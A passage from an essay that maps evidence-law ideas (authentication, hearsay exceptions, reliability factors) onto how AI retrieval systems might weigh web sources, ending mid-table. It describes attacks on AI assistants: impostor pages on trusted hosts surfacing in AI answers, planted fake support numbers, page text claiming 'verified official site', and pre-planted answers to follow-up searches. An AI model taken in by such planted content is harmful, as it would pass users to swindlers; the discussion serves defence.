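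The committee has had few disputes to learn from. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a survey answered by 931 federal judges, 45% of those asked. Fifteen of them had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. That count misses any fake that nobody questioned. One judge's reply led the committee to a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated audiovisual evidence had helped get someone indicted. Nobody has established that AI produced the evidence, and the public record gives no sign that a forensic examination exposed it.

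On October 15, 2026, the committee met in Boston and heard from a panel of specialists. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson of OpenAI doubted that a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future, and that Devin Norder of Meta said people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, had proposed eight kinds of evidence that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who had held it. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight concern what someone can see or hear in the item.

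The meeting seems to have produced testimony but no new rule. Five days later, Brinsa still described 901(c) as a working draft that the committee had not approved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* goes further, describing officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

Experimental evidence supports the panel's pessimism about human judgment. In a study presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Participants did slightly worse than chance overall, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. They tended to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine but to dismiss genuine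 video and text as fabricated. Legal training didn't help, and participants were most confident about the medium they judged worst.

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would let a challenger trigger an inquiry by giving a specific, articulable reason to suspect AI. This seems easier to meet than the committee's first step. Courts would then routinely consider technical screening and the file's history.

The study is strong evidence that a page doesn't deserve trust just because it reads as if a person wrote it. But knowing whether AI wrote a page doesn't establish who published it. A manufacturer may use a chatbot to draft a genuine recall notice, and a swindler may type a false one by hand. A system that used even a perfect detector of AI text to decide which notice was official would get both cases wrong.

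### Checks a machine can make

Software has better ways to establish origin than reading the prose. Each corresponds loosely to one of the legal routes.

| Check | Nearest legal route | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and certificate | Distinctive characteristics, 901(b)(4) | The page came from a server authorized to use this domain | Who owns the domain, and which user wrote the page |
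| Digital signature | Process or system, 901(b)(9) | Someone with a particular secret key signed this exact text | Who had the key, and whether the notice is still in force |
| Hash | Certified copy, 902(14) | This copy matches a reference copy | Who wrote the reference copy |
| C2PA content credentials | Certified record, 902(13) | A signer attached this history to this file | Whether the history is accurate |
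| Archived copy | Witness with knowledge, 901(b)(1) | This address displayed this text on that date | Who controlled the address then |

A web *certificate* is a file in which a certificate authority, a company or nonprofit whose certificates browsers accept, links a domain name to an encryption key. For the most common kind, the authority only checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking them to put a particular file on the site. Scammers can pass that check for domains they have bought. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, found certificates on 84% of phishing sites in late 2020. Even if every genuine site has one, a certificate is only about 1.2 times as likely to appear on a genuine site as on a phishing site (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.84).

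Some certificates also name a company, but company names aren't unique. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a business in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, separate from the well-known payments company, and obtained a certificate in that name.

The system therefore needs to check whether this domain belongs to this manufacturer. It can compare the retrieved page's domain with the one given in the kettle's manual or in a regulator's recall notice. It has to compare the registered part of the address, since a swindler can put the manufacturer's name in front of their own domain. The system still has to trust the manual or the regulator, but a regulator's site is usually easier to identify than a small manufacturer's.

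*Digital signatures* would give stronger evidence. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If someone changes one digit of a telephone number, verification fails. But few ordinary web pages carry such a signature. Website encryption protects the connection between the server and the visitor but doesn't give the visitor a signed page to show anyone else. A model that gets its text from a search company's index relies on that company's record of where the page came from.

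Hashes are most useful after a page has entered a collection. An operator who stores a hash of each document when someone vets it can later detect changes to the text, provided the attacker couldn't also change the stored hash. Hashes won't help much in recognizing the three copied news stories about the kettle, because a different headline or date produces a completely different hash.

*Content credentials* are signed records of how someone made and edited a file. Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies* lists Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the members of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops them. Credentials could show that a photograph of a broken kettle handle came from a particular camera, but not that the kettle broke in normal use or that the camera photographed the kettle itself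 rather than a picture of it on a screen. A system can infer very little from missing credentials, because most files have none and people can easily remove them.

An archived copy can show that a supposedly long-established site appeared last week, or that a domain once belonged to a different business. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court accepted old web pages from the Internet Archive after an employee explained how the organization captures pages and compared the printouts with the archive's own copies. Archives also save impostors' pages, so an archived copy doesn't prove that a page came from its claimed publisher.

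### User posts on a reputable host

All of these checks can succeed and still give the wrong publisher when a site lets the public write on it. A large blogging service has a valid certificate and a well-known domain, and an archive may hold an identical copy of the page, but none of this identifies the customer who wrote the text. The evidence in *Vayner* had the same gap. *Large Language Models Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (2025), by the security company Netcraft, describes a case in which someone asked Perplexity, an AI search service, where to log in to the bank Wells Fargo. The first link led to an imitation of the bank's page on Google's free website builder, which a rule that trusts Google's domain would have accepted.

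When a site hosts pages for many customers, the system should treat the account as the publisher. Some hosts give each customer a separate subdomain, and software can recognize many of these hosts from a public list maintained by volunteers. Other hosts put everyone's pages under one domain name and distinguish customers only by the rest of the address, so the software needs a rule for each host. A link from a manufacturer's own site to an account is good evidence that the account is official, but a link from the account to the manufacturer's site is not, because anyone can add one.

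The reliability of a verification badge depends on what the platform checked before awarding it. In November 2022, Twitter began selling the blue tick that had previously marked verified accounts. A buyer then posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free.

Ordinary software has to run most of these checks, because a model can't perform them by reading the page. The software also has to pass the results to the model separately from the page's text. Otherwise an impostor could write "verified official site" at the top of the page, and the model might mistake that for the system's own finding.

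### Fake companies in AI answers

Customer-support numbers are an attractive target for impostors because people often ask for them when worried and in a hurry, and a caller who reaches a swindler may hand over card details without ever visiting a suspicious site. In September 2026 a campaign planted false support contacts for AI assistants to pick up. An impostor can copy a company's real opening hours and product names, so checking the other facts on a page with a false number won't expose it. Comparing the number with the one on the company's own domain probably will, unless the impostor has broken into that site.

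A test of AI shopping answers in November 2026 found risky sites in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. If the risk were the same for every question and independent between questions, someone who asked ten questions would have an 80% chance of seeing at least one risky site with Perplexity, 57% with ChatGPT and 34% with Gemini.

However, "risky" covers more than impersonation. A shop can trade under its own name, on a domain it owns, and never send the goods. Authentication would correctly identify the shop as the page's publisher, but the customer would still lose their money.

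## What the hearsay exceptions say about reliable statements

Even a correctly identified publisher can be mistaken or lie. Courts face the same problem when a party wants to prove a fact with the words of someone who isn't there to answer questions. In US law, *hearsay* is a statement made outside the current proceeding that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Federal courts exclude hearsay unless one of nearly thirty exceptions applies.

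All five kettle pages would be hearsay in a trial about whether the manufacturer recalled the kettle, and so would almost anything else a search returns. Software can already help identify hearsay. In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) wrote the definition as a formal rule, had language models extract the relevant facts from a description of a case, and used a logic program to draw the conclusion. Over three kinds of task, including this one, this method did better than ordinary prompting. But since nearly every page is hearsay, a retrieval system can't use the label to decide which pages to trust. The exceptions are more useful, because each depends on a reason for believing a certain kind of statement.

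The definition also has a gap, because it covers only what a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a map was not hearsay. A product page that a program wrote and nobody read might also fall outside the rule, though it needs checking at least as much.

### Why courts distrust second-hand statements

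The committee that drafted the federal rules explained its reasoning in notes printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013). A speaker may have misperceived an event, may remember it wrongly, or may describe it in words that the listener misunderstands. The speaker may also be lying, though the committee considered insincerity an aspect of the other dangers. Courts try to control these dangers by having witnesses take an oath, testify in person and face cross-examination (questioning by the opposing side). Someone who writes a web page has usually done none of these things.

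Even so, the committee knew of nobody who wanted to exclude all hearsay. Some unsworn statements are better than much sworn testimony, and if the alternative is no evidence at all, it would be "only clear folly" to do without hearsay. Almost all the text available to a retrieval system is hearsay, so excluding it would leave the system with almost no evidence.

Richard Friedman, David Schum and other scholars who apply probability to evidence law break a report into steps. In a simple version, the speaker first comes to believe something and then reports it. Let b be the chance that the speaker believes the claim if it is true, and b′ the chance if it is false. Let h be the chance that a speaker who believes the claim reports it, and f the chance that a speaker who doesn't believe it reports it anyway. Then

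likelihood ratio = [h × b + f × (1 − b)] ÷ [h × b′ + f × (1 − b′)]

Poor perception and memory bring b and b′ closer together, and dishonesty raises f. With invented figures of 90% for b, 5% for b′, 80% for h and 2% for f, the ratio is about 12. If a motive to lie raises f to 20%, the ratio falls to about 3. This drop illustrates why courts care so much about motive. Most of the exceptions rely on a circumstance that should keep f low.

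### Spontaneous statements

Rule 803(1) lets courts admit a description of an event that the speaker gave during the event or immediately afterward, on the theory that the speaker had no time to plan a lie. Rule 803(2) lets them admit an *excited utterance*, a statement about a startling event from someone still under the stress of it, on the theory that excitement briefly keeps people from reflecting enough to lie.

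A system could look for a time stamp close to the event and a first-person account in the present tense, such as a post reading "the handle just came off in my hand". Anyone can imitate the style. A platform's time stamp is harder to fake, but it doesn't show when the handle broke or whether it broke at all. According to the committee's notes, courts hesitate to accept an unidentified bystander's statement as the only proof that the bystander saw the event. A system should be just as hesitant about an anonymous post about a kettle.

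Robert Hutchins and Donald Slesinger objected in 1928 that excitement also makes people observe less accurately. Suppose excitement eliminates lying, so that f is zero, but lowers b to 70% and raises b′ to 15%. The ratio is then 4.7, well below the calm speaker's 12. In a separate opinion in *United States v. Boyce* (2014), Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, also doubted that excitement prevents lying, citing research that found people can make up a lie in less than a second.

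The better argument for trusting statements made soon after an event is that the speaker has had little time to forget. A system could reasonably prefer an early post for details such as the time of an accident, but it shouldn't assume that the post's author is more honest.

### Records that someone has a duty to keep

Rule 803(6) covers routine business records, and Rule 803(8) covers the records of public offices. The committee's notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office edition suggest that business records may be reliable because businesses check them systematically and act on them, and because employees form habits of precision and have a duty to be accurate. For public records, the committee assumed that officials do their duty and would be unlikely to remember the details without the record.

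Software can recognize such records fairly well because their entries have the same fields, are numbered in sequence and are dated close to the events, as in a regulator's list of product recalls. But the person who supplied the information must also have had a duty to be accurate. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court excluded a police officer's accident report because he had taken the information from bystanders, who had no such duty. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission likewise publishes consumers' complaints at an official web address without guaranteeing their accuracy.

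Rules 803(7) and 803(10) let a party use the absence of a record as evidence that something didn't happen. Suppose the assistant has 90% credence in the recall after reading the notice, then finds no entry in the regulator's list. If the regulator normally lists 95% of genuine recalls by that stage, the credence falls to 31%. If the notice is a day old and the regulator lists only 30% of recalls that quickly, the credence falls only to 86%. But Rule 803(10) requires a "diligent search", and five results from a general web search don't qualify, so the system would have to query the regulator's list directly.

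Once a party shows that a record meets the basic conditions, the court presumes that the record is trustworthy. Since 2014, the opponent has had to show that it isn't. According to notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2021), the opponent can do this without introducing evidence, for example by arguing that a company prepared the record with a lawsuit in mind and that the record favors the company.

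An adversary can copy a regulator's format in an afternoon and fill a fake site with ten years of numbered entries, so the format is poor evidence until the system has checked the domain. Real businesses can also produce misleading routine records, as the Supreme Court warned in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943).

### An accident report written for a lawsuit

On the night of December 25, 1940, an accident at a railroad crossing in Massachusetts injured a man named Hoffman and killed his wife. He sued, and the jury had to decide whether the train's crew had failed to ring a bell, blow a whistle or keep a light burning at the front. Two days after the accident, an assistant superintendent of the railroad and a representative of the state's utilities commission had interviewed the train's engineer about it at a railroad freight office. The engineer died before the trial.

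The railroad offered his signed statement as a business record, and offered to prove that it took such statements regularly. The trial judge excluded it, and the jury awarded Hoffman damages. The railroad lost its appeal in *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), where the Second Circuit majority described the statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". The judges also quoted an old shipping case on self-serving accounts of voyages, in which "the waves are almost always mountain high".

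The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the statement was inadmissible, but relied less on the engineer's motives. Justice William Douglas wrote that a railroad needs payrolls, bills and accounts to run its trains, but the main use of these reports was "in litigating, not in railroading". If regularity were enough, any company could routinely record its own version of accidents and use the reports to defend itself.

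A kettle manufacturer could do much the same by publishing numbered bulletins in which its engineers inspect broken handles and blame the customers. A system could identify such a document by checking whether a dispute had begun before it was written, whether its author was a party to the dispute, and whether the company would have needed the document if nobody had complained.

A motive to misrepresent shouldn't disqualify a record by itself. Judge Charles Clark, who dissented in the appeals court, thought that a test based on motive could exclude nearly every grocer's account book. Dignan's *Evidence-Hearsay-Admissibility of Accident Reports* discusses a 1962 decision about a report that a seaman's superior had to prepare to accompany the seaman's claim for compensation. Two of the three appeals judges considered the report admissible. A retrieval system should respond to a motive to misrepresent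 by raising f rather than discarding the page.

### Publications that other people rely on

Rule 803(17) covers market quotations, directories and similar compilations that the public or people in an occupation generally rely on. The committee reasoned that compilers try to be accurate because they want people to keep relying on their work. This incentive works best when errors are harmful and quickly noticed. A trader who loses money because of a wrong price will complain that day, but readers of a false article about kettles may never learn that it was wrong.

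A system can count links, citations and mentions in professional guides, but an adversary can fake all of them, and even genuine popularity may only mean that a page is easy to find. Telephone directories were a traditional example of this exception, yet false support numbers are now a common way to deceive people who ask AI assistants for help. A system should therefore give more weight to links from users who would suffer from an error, such as a repair association that links to a parts list.

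Rule 803(18) covers learned treatises and periodicals. Their authors have reputations to protect and write for other professionals, who can expose mistakes. But the committee worried that jurors would misunderstand a treatise without help, so a party can use one as proof only with an expert on the stand. The jury hears the passage but doesn't receive the book as an exhibit. A retrieval system that quotes a medical textbook to a patient usually has no expert present. Its answer may be wrong even when the textbook is right, because the passage may concern a different kind of patient.

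### Statements that cost the speaker something

Rule 804(b)(3) applies when the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Damage here includes losing money or property, or risking a lawsuit or prosecution. This helps to answer why a company's announcement of a fault in its own product should count as evidence. A recall costs the manufacturer money and invites lawsuits, so it has little reason to announce one without a real fault. (If the owner sued the manufacturer, the hearsay rule wouldn't keep the notice out in any case, because courts treat an opposing party's own statement separately.)

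A system could compare a claim with its author's interests. A forum poster, for example, loses nothing by calling a recall a hoax. A model may be quite good at this comparison because it mostly requires ordinary knowledge of what companies and people want.

This exception depends completely on authentication. A forged recall notice costs the manufacturer money but the forger almost nothing, just as the false announcement of free insulin cost only Eli Lilly. An apparent admission can also serve the speaker. The committee gave the example of a suspect in custody who admits guilt and implicates someone else, perhaps to win favor with the authorities. Similarly, a manufacturer might admit to a loose handle to distract from a worse electrical fault.

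### Trustworthy statements that fit no category

In 1957 the clock tower of the courthouse in Selma, Alabama, collapsed. The county blamed lightning, which its insurance covered, and pointed to charred timbers in the ruins. The insurers blamed a weak structure and, to explain the charring, offered an unsigned 58-year-old article from a local newspaper about a fire in the courthouse during its construction.

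In *Dallas County v. Commercial Union Assurance Co.* (1961), the court admitted a newspaper article about a courthouse fire, although it fitted none of the recognized exceptions. The judges found it inconceivable that a small-town reporter would describe a courthouse fire that hadn't happened. Senators later cited the case to argue for a residual exception, which is now Rule 807. Under the current rule, a judge considers all the circumstances of a statement and any corroborating evidence. The statement must also be more useful on the point than other evidence the party offering it could reasonably obtain.

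A model should check whether a claim's original readers could easily have verified it and would have known where to find the reporter. A local report that a road is closed meets this test, but a local report of a national kettle recall mostly doesn't. An adversary can invent a local newspaper with no local readers and plant other pages to corroborate it, so corroboration helps only if those pages didn't come from the same source.

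The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to Standing Committee* (2017) describes two years of work on whether to widen the residual exception. The committee decided that the risks outweighed the rewards.

### The end of the exception for old documents

For decades, Rule 803(16) let in statements from any authentic document at least 20 years old. The drafters thought that authentication reduced the risk of mistakes and that age showed the author had written before the current dispute arose. Nobody had to show that the author was honest or well informed.

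An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2017, just before the first documents from 1998 would have turned 20, limited the exception to documents from before January 1, 1998. In its note, printed in the later U.S. Government Publishing Office edition, the committee cited the risk that the exception would admit "vast amounts of unreliable electronically stored information". The committee considered keeping the exception for paper but could find no useful line between paper and electronic documents, because people print electronic files and scan paper ones. It admitted that the cutoff date was somewhat arbitrary and denied that old documents are unreliable as a class. Parties can still use newer documents that meet the conditions of the business-records or residual exceptions.

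The old rule worked tolerably well when few documents survived for 20 years, but storage is now so cheap that survival shows very little about a document.

A genuine early date shows that the author wasn't reacting to a later dispute, but a retrieval system can't assume that text is old because its domain or listed date is. A swindler can buy an expired domain with a long history or put a false date on a new page, and the owner of an old page can rewrite it. The amended exception doesn't cover words added to a document after the cutoff, but a search index that keeps only the latest text of each page can't separate those additions from the original.

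### The English list of factors

In England and Wales, by contrast, section 1 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* bars civil courts from excluding evidence because it is hearsay. Section 4 requires them to consider anything that reasonably bears on the hearsay's reliability, and lists six factors in particular.

| Factor | Applied to the kettle pages |
|---|---|
| (a) Whether the party could reasonably have produced the original speaker | The owner can telephone the manufacturer using the number in the kettle's manual. Nobody can easily reach the anonymous poster. |
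| (b) Whether the speaker made the statement at the time of the events | A recall notice is contemporary with the recall it announces, but not with the accidents that led to it. |
| (c) Whether it involves multiple hearsay | The three news pages probably repeat another account. A genuine notice is the manufacturer's own statement about its own decision. |
| (d) Whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent | The manufacturer has a motive to understate the danger but little motive to invent it. A forger may want customers' card details. The poster's motive is unknown. |
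| (e) Whether it is an edited account, or the speaker made it with others or for a particular purpose | Lawyers have probably edited the notice. The identical news pages suggest a shared text. |
| (f) Whether the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent proper evaluation | The poster accuses the other sources but gives no evidence that anyone could check. |

Factors (d) and (e) suggest trusting different parts of the notice to different degrees. A genuine notice is strong evidence that the manufacturer recalled the kettle, but weaker evidence that the handle comes loose only when the kettle is full. A cautious assistant could tell the owner to stop using the kettle altogether.

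Parliament gave the factors no numerical weights, and they overlap. The identical wording of the news pages counts against them under both (c) and (e), so subtracting points for each factor would penalize the pages twice for one fact. The factors are more useful as a checklist for estimating a single likelihood ratio. Coroners, who investigate deaths, use the list in a similar way. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Law Sheets No 4 Hearsay Evidence* (2020) suggests that they consult it and warns that false motives can make it dangerous to give some evidence much weight.

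### Excluding a statement or giving it less weight

Jeremy Bentham argued in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827) that excluding evidence leads courts to wrong decisions, and that the weaknesses of hearsay are reasons to give it less weight. He still wanted courts to hear the original witness whenever one was available. Under Bayes' rule, any report with a likelihood ratio other than 1 contains some information, even when its author has a motive to lie. Posner wanted to replace much of the American system with a simplified residual exception, under which courts would admit reliable hearsay if a jury could understand its limits.

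In 1961 Jack Weinstein, a law professor who later became a federal judge, proposed that judges assess each hearsay statement individually. The drafters of the federal rules rejected this because it would give judges too much discretion, make rulings less predictable and complicate preparation for trial. These are good reasons in court, but they matter much less to someone asking a language model about a kettle.

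Courts also exclude hearsay for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a judge can't override that right by finding an absent witness's statement to the police reliable. Nobody's liberty depends on the kettle answer, but the parallel with a criminal trial is closer when a user asks whether a named person committed a crime, because the accused has no chance to reply.

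Judges also exclude hearsay because they fear that jurors will overvalue it. English judges decide most civil cases without a jury, which made it easier for Parliament to admit hearsay. The fear about jurors may be exaggerated. In a mock-trial experiment published in 1992, Peter Miene, Roger Park and Eugene Borgida found that jurors gave hearsay less weight than eyewitness testimony.

A model might likewise overvalue a persuasive page. If a report has a ratio of 3.2 and the starting odds are even, the right credence is 76%. A reader who treats the ratio as 12 will reach 92%, which is 16 points too high, but excluding the report leaves the credence at 50%, which is 26 points too low. Overvaluing the report is therefore better than ignoring it. But if the true ratio is 1.2, the right credence is 55%, so the same reader ends up almost 40 points too high, while exclusion is only about 5 points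 off. A filter is most useful for pages that are persuasive but nearly worthless as evidence, and other pages are better left in with information about their weaknesses.

### Follow-up searches in place of cross-examination

English civil procedure has two separate ways to test an absent speaker. Section 3 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* allows rules that let the other side call the speaker as a witness and cross-examine them. If nobody calls the speaker, section 5 lets the other side attack the speaker's credibility and produce inconsistent statements the speaker made before or afterward.

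A model can do much of what section 5 permits by running a follow-up search. It might find that the forum poster calls every recall a hoax, or that the manufacturer later withdrew or extended the notice. It can also look for signs that the poster had some way of knowing, such as a job at the factory.

A language model can't cross-examine whoever wrote a page it retrieves. A lying witness has to improvise when a lawyer asks something unexpected, but someone who plants false pages can predict the obvious follow-up searches and plant answers to those too. If one false page announces a kettle recall, for example, another may answer the query "is the kettle recall real". The results of a follow-up search are also hearsay, so a second search helps most when it reaches a source that the first author doesn't control. It also helps to check details that a forger had little reason to get right, such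 as whether the batch numbers in the recall notice have the same format as the one on the bottom of the owner's kettle.

American law has recently moved toward relying more on cross-examination and less on the oath. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court adopted an amendment to Rule 801, set to take effect on December 1, 2026. The amended rule lets a party use a witness's earlier contradictory statement to prove the facts in it, even if the witness didn't make it under oath. The witness must still testify and face cross-examination about the statement.

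Cross-examination may not deserve all this confidence. The federal rules' drafters wrote of the "belief, or perhaps hope" that it exposes errors. A model also loses little by being unable to watch an author's face, since people are poor at detecting lies that way. It loses more by being unable to ask the author for details. The kettle's owner can make up for most of that by calling the number in the manual and asking which batches the manufacturer has recalled.

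## Estimating how reliable a source is

Under the hearsay exceptions, courts judge a statement mainly by its kind and circumstances. A retrieval system can also use the source's track record. If a repair association's website has answered 90% of past yes-or-no questions about recalls correctly, and is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, its next report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Estimating that 90% is hard because checking the source's past answers seems to require knowing the right ones.

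### What a novice can find out about an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice can't judge. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these kinds of evidence. He points out that a novice can check some of an expert's past answers, because some questions are hard only for a while. Today it takes an astronomer to say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day anyone there will know. Software can collect this kind of evidence in bulk. For example, it could store what each site reported about rumored recalls and check months later which recalls reached the regulator's list.

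Credentials are valuable largely because people with proven track records are well placed to train and certify others. A system can look up a doctor's license, or its operators can commission their own appraisals. *TrustRAG* describes a design in which a committee of experts scores documents in advance. The designers state that a high score means the committee endorsed the document, not that the document is true, and they assume that enough of the committee is honest.

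As an example of how interests can bias a source, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may sponsor research on more promising drugs. A system can extract funding statements from papers, but only if the authors disclosed their funding.

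Arguments are harder to use because a novice usually can't tell whether the premises are true. Goldman suggests watching whether one expert keeps answering the other's objections while her own go unanswered. He concedes that quick, smooth replies may only show debating skill. Asking a model for its own impression of a source's trustworthiness may not add much. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a small model rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers, and its score on a test of truthfulness rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

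Agreement from other experts is easy to count but adds nothing if they merely repeat one another, like a guru's followers.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on Goldman's problem. That pessimism is easier to accept about a juror, who can't leave the courtroom to research two expert witnesses, than about a program that can grade thousands of old answers overnight.

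### Truth discovery step by step

*Truth discovery* is a family of methods that estimate the right answers and the reliability of the sources at the same time. Suppose three websites, A, B and C, have each answered the same ten yes-or-no questions about past recalls, and nobody has an answer key. All three agree on one question. B disagrees with the other two on four questions, C does on another four, and A does on the remaining one.

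1. Guess the answers by taking the majority view on each question.
2. Score each site against the guesses. A matches nine of the ten, and B and C match six each, so their estimated reliabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.
3. Give each site a weight of log(r/(1 − r)), where r is its reliability. With natural logarithms, A gets 2.20, and B and C get 0.41 each.
4. Vote again with these weights. On the last question, A's 2.20 beats the combined 0.81 of B and C, so the guess changes to A's answer.
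5. Return to step 2 and continue until the answers stop changing.

The weight comes from Bayes' rule. On a yes-or-no question, r/(1 − r) is the likelihood ratio of a report, and taking logarithms turns multiplying ratios into adding votes. Starting from even odds, the odds in favor of A's answer are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, which is a credence of 80%. Outvoting A would take six sites like B. A site that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right 10% of the time gets −2.20, so its "yes" is evidence for "no". All of this assumes that the sites make mistakes independently.

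In the next round A matches all ten guesses, and its weight becomes infinite. Ten questions can't show that a site is infallible, so a sensible system pulls the estimates toward one half, for example by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record. A then scores 11/12, for a weight of 2.40, while B and C score exactly one half, for a weight of zero. The system now accepts A's answer to every question based only on the pattern of agreement among three websites, and B and C could still have been right about the last question.

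The result can also change when a question has more possible answers. Suppose the question is which month a recall began, and a mistaken site is equally likely to give any of ten wrong answers. The likelihood ratio is then 10r/(1 − r), which is 90 for A and 15 for each of the others. B and C together reach 225 and outvote A, because two careless sites would rarely give the same wrong month by chance, though they easily could if the same person wrote both.

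### From patient records to the web

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate how often different observers make mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true facts. Their method alternates between estimating the probability of each possible answer and estimating the observers' error rates. It gives each observer a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, which a single reliability score can't capture. For example, a cautious regulator might announce 70% of genuine recalls promptly but almost never announce a false one. Its announcements would then be very strong evidence of a recall, but its silence would be only weak evidence against one.

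TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu introduced in 2007, applied a similar loop to websites, including online bookshops that listed different authors for the same book. It gave a site of reliability r a weight of −log(1 − r). That weight is never negative, so even a site that was nearly always wrong added a little support to any claim it published.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google then tried the approach on more than two billion web pages in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They used software to extract 2.8 billion simple facts, such as people's nationalities, and gave every source a default reliability of 0.8 before running the loop. Their main difficulty was that the software misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong. In their illustration, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but after five extraction programs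 of varying quality have read the pages, the count is twelve to twelve. The researchers therefore estimated the programs' error rates separately from the pages'. Language models misread pages too, and a system that ignores this will count the model's errors against the sources.

The scores differed sharply from PageRank, Google's link-based measure of importance. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

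Twelve of the 100 sites failed the check because too many of their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site's statement that each film is in Hindi. A dishonest site could earn a high score by publishing facts like these. Coverage was also low, because only about 119 million pages, roughly 6%, yielded the minimum of five facts.

### Reliability scores in retrieval systems

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies truth discovery to RAG. Before deployment, a language model answers a set of test questions from each source separately. If the source's documents don't support an answer, another program replaces it with "I don't know". Answers with the same meaning count as one. The system then votes, scores and reweights as above, except that a source's weight is N × r − 1, where N is the number of sources.

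In one example, two of six sources date a television season to November 2018, one dates it to November 2017, and the other three give no date. A simple majority vote picks 2018, which is wrong. The two sources that give 2018 have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, while the one that gives 2017 has 0.89, so the weighted vote favors 2017 by 4.34 to 1.48.

For each question, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable and stops when four have answered. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model had to process by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 68.9% when the system used the four most reliable sources whether or not they had anything relevant.

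Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on two politicians and an account that posts breaking news, using Google News to check their claims. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, while human fact-checking gave 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. This is encouraging, but news outlets had already covered many of the politicians' claims. The politicians' scores are also based only on statements that a fact-checking site chose to examine, which are probably more doubtful than their other statements.

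A cruder approach is to assign reliability by type of source. In the July 2026 experiment on health documents, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiplied each document's similarity score by a fixed number, chosen by judgment: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Among the top five results for each of ten questions, 50 in all, the number of relevant documents rose from 24 to 36. The number of misleading ones fell only from 16 to 14, and it increased for two of the questions.

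Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in September, start from users' ratings of some documents and spread them to the rest. Their system links documents that support each other or share a source, and also links documents that contradict each other. It then looks for trust scores between 0 and 1 that minimize the sum of three kinds of penalty:

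- w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² for each supporting pair, which pulls their scores together
- w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² for each contradicting pair, which pushes one score up and the other down
- (τᵢ − yᵢ)² for each document that a user has rated, where y is close to 1 for a good rating and close to 0 for a bad one

Here τ is a document's trust score and w is the system's confidence in the link. Without any ratings, a score of 0.5 for every document would make all the penalties zero. Agreement and contradiction can sort documents into groups, but they can't show which group is right. Once a user rates one document as trustworthy, scores rise for the documents in its group and fall for those in opposing groups.

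The system ranks documents by 0.6 × trust + 0.4 × similarity. With ratings for 30% of documents, the share of factual documents in the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%, depending on the dataset and retriever. Answers were correct 3 to 11 percentage points more often than with the best competing method. Using the same ratings without spreading them to other documents gave a much smaller gain. However, the researchers simulated the ratings, and on two of the three datasets they also invented the sources. Real websites mix true and false documents, but the researchers put them in separate groups, so one bad rating counted against a group in which every document was false.

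Each of these experiments tested a particular kind of attack, and a capable attacker would choose a different one.

| Method | Attack in the experiments | Attack that would defeat it |
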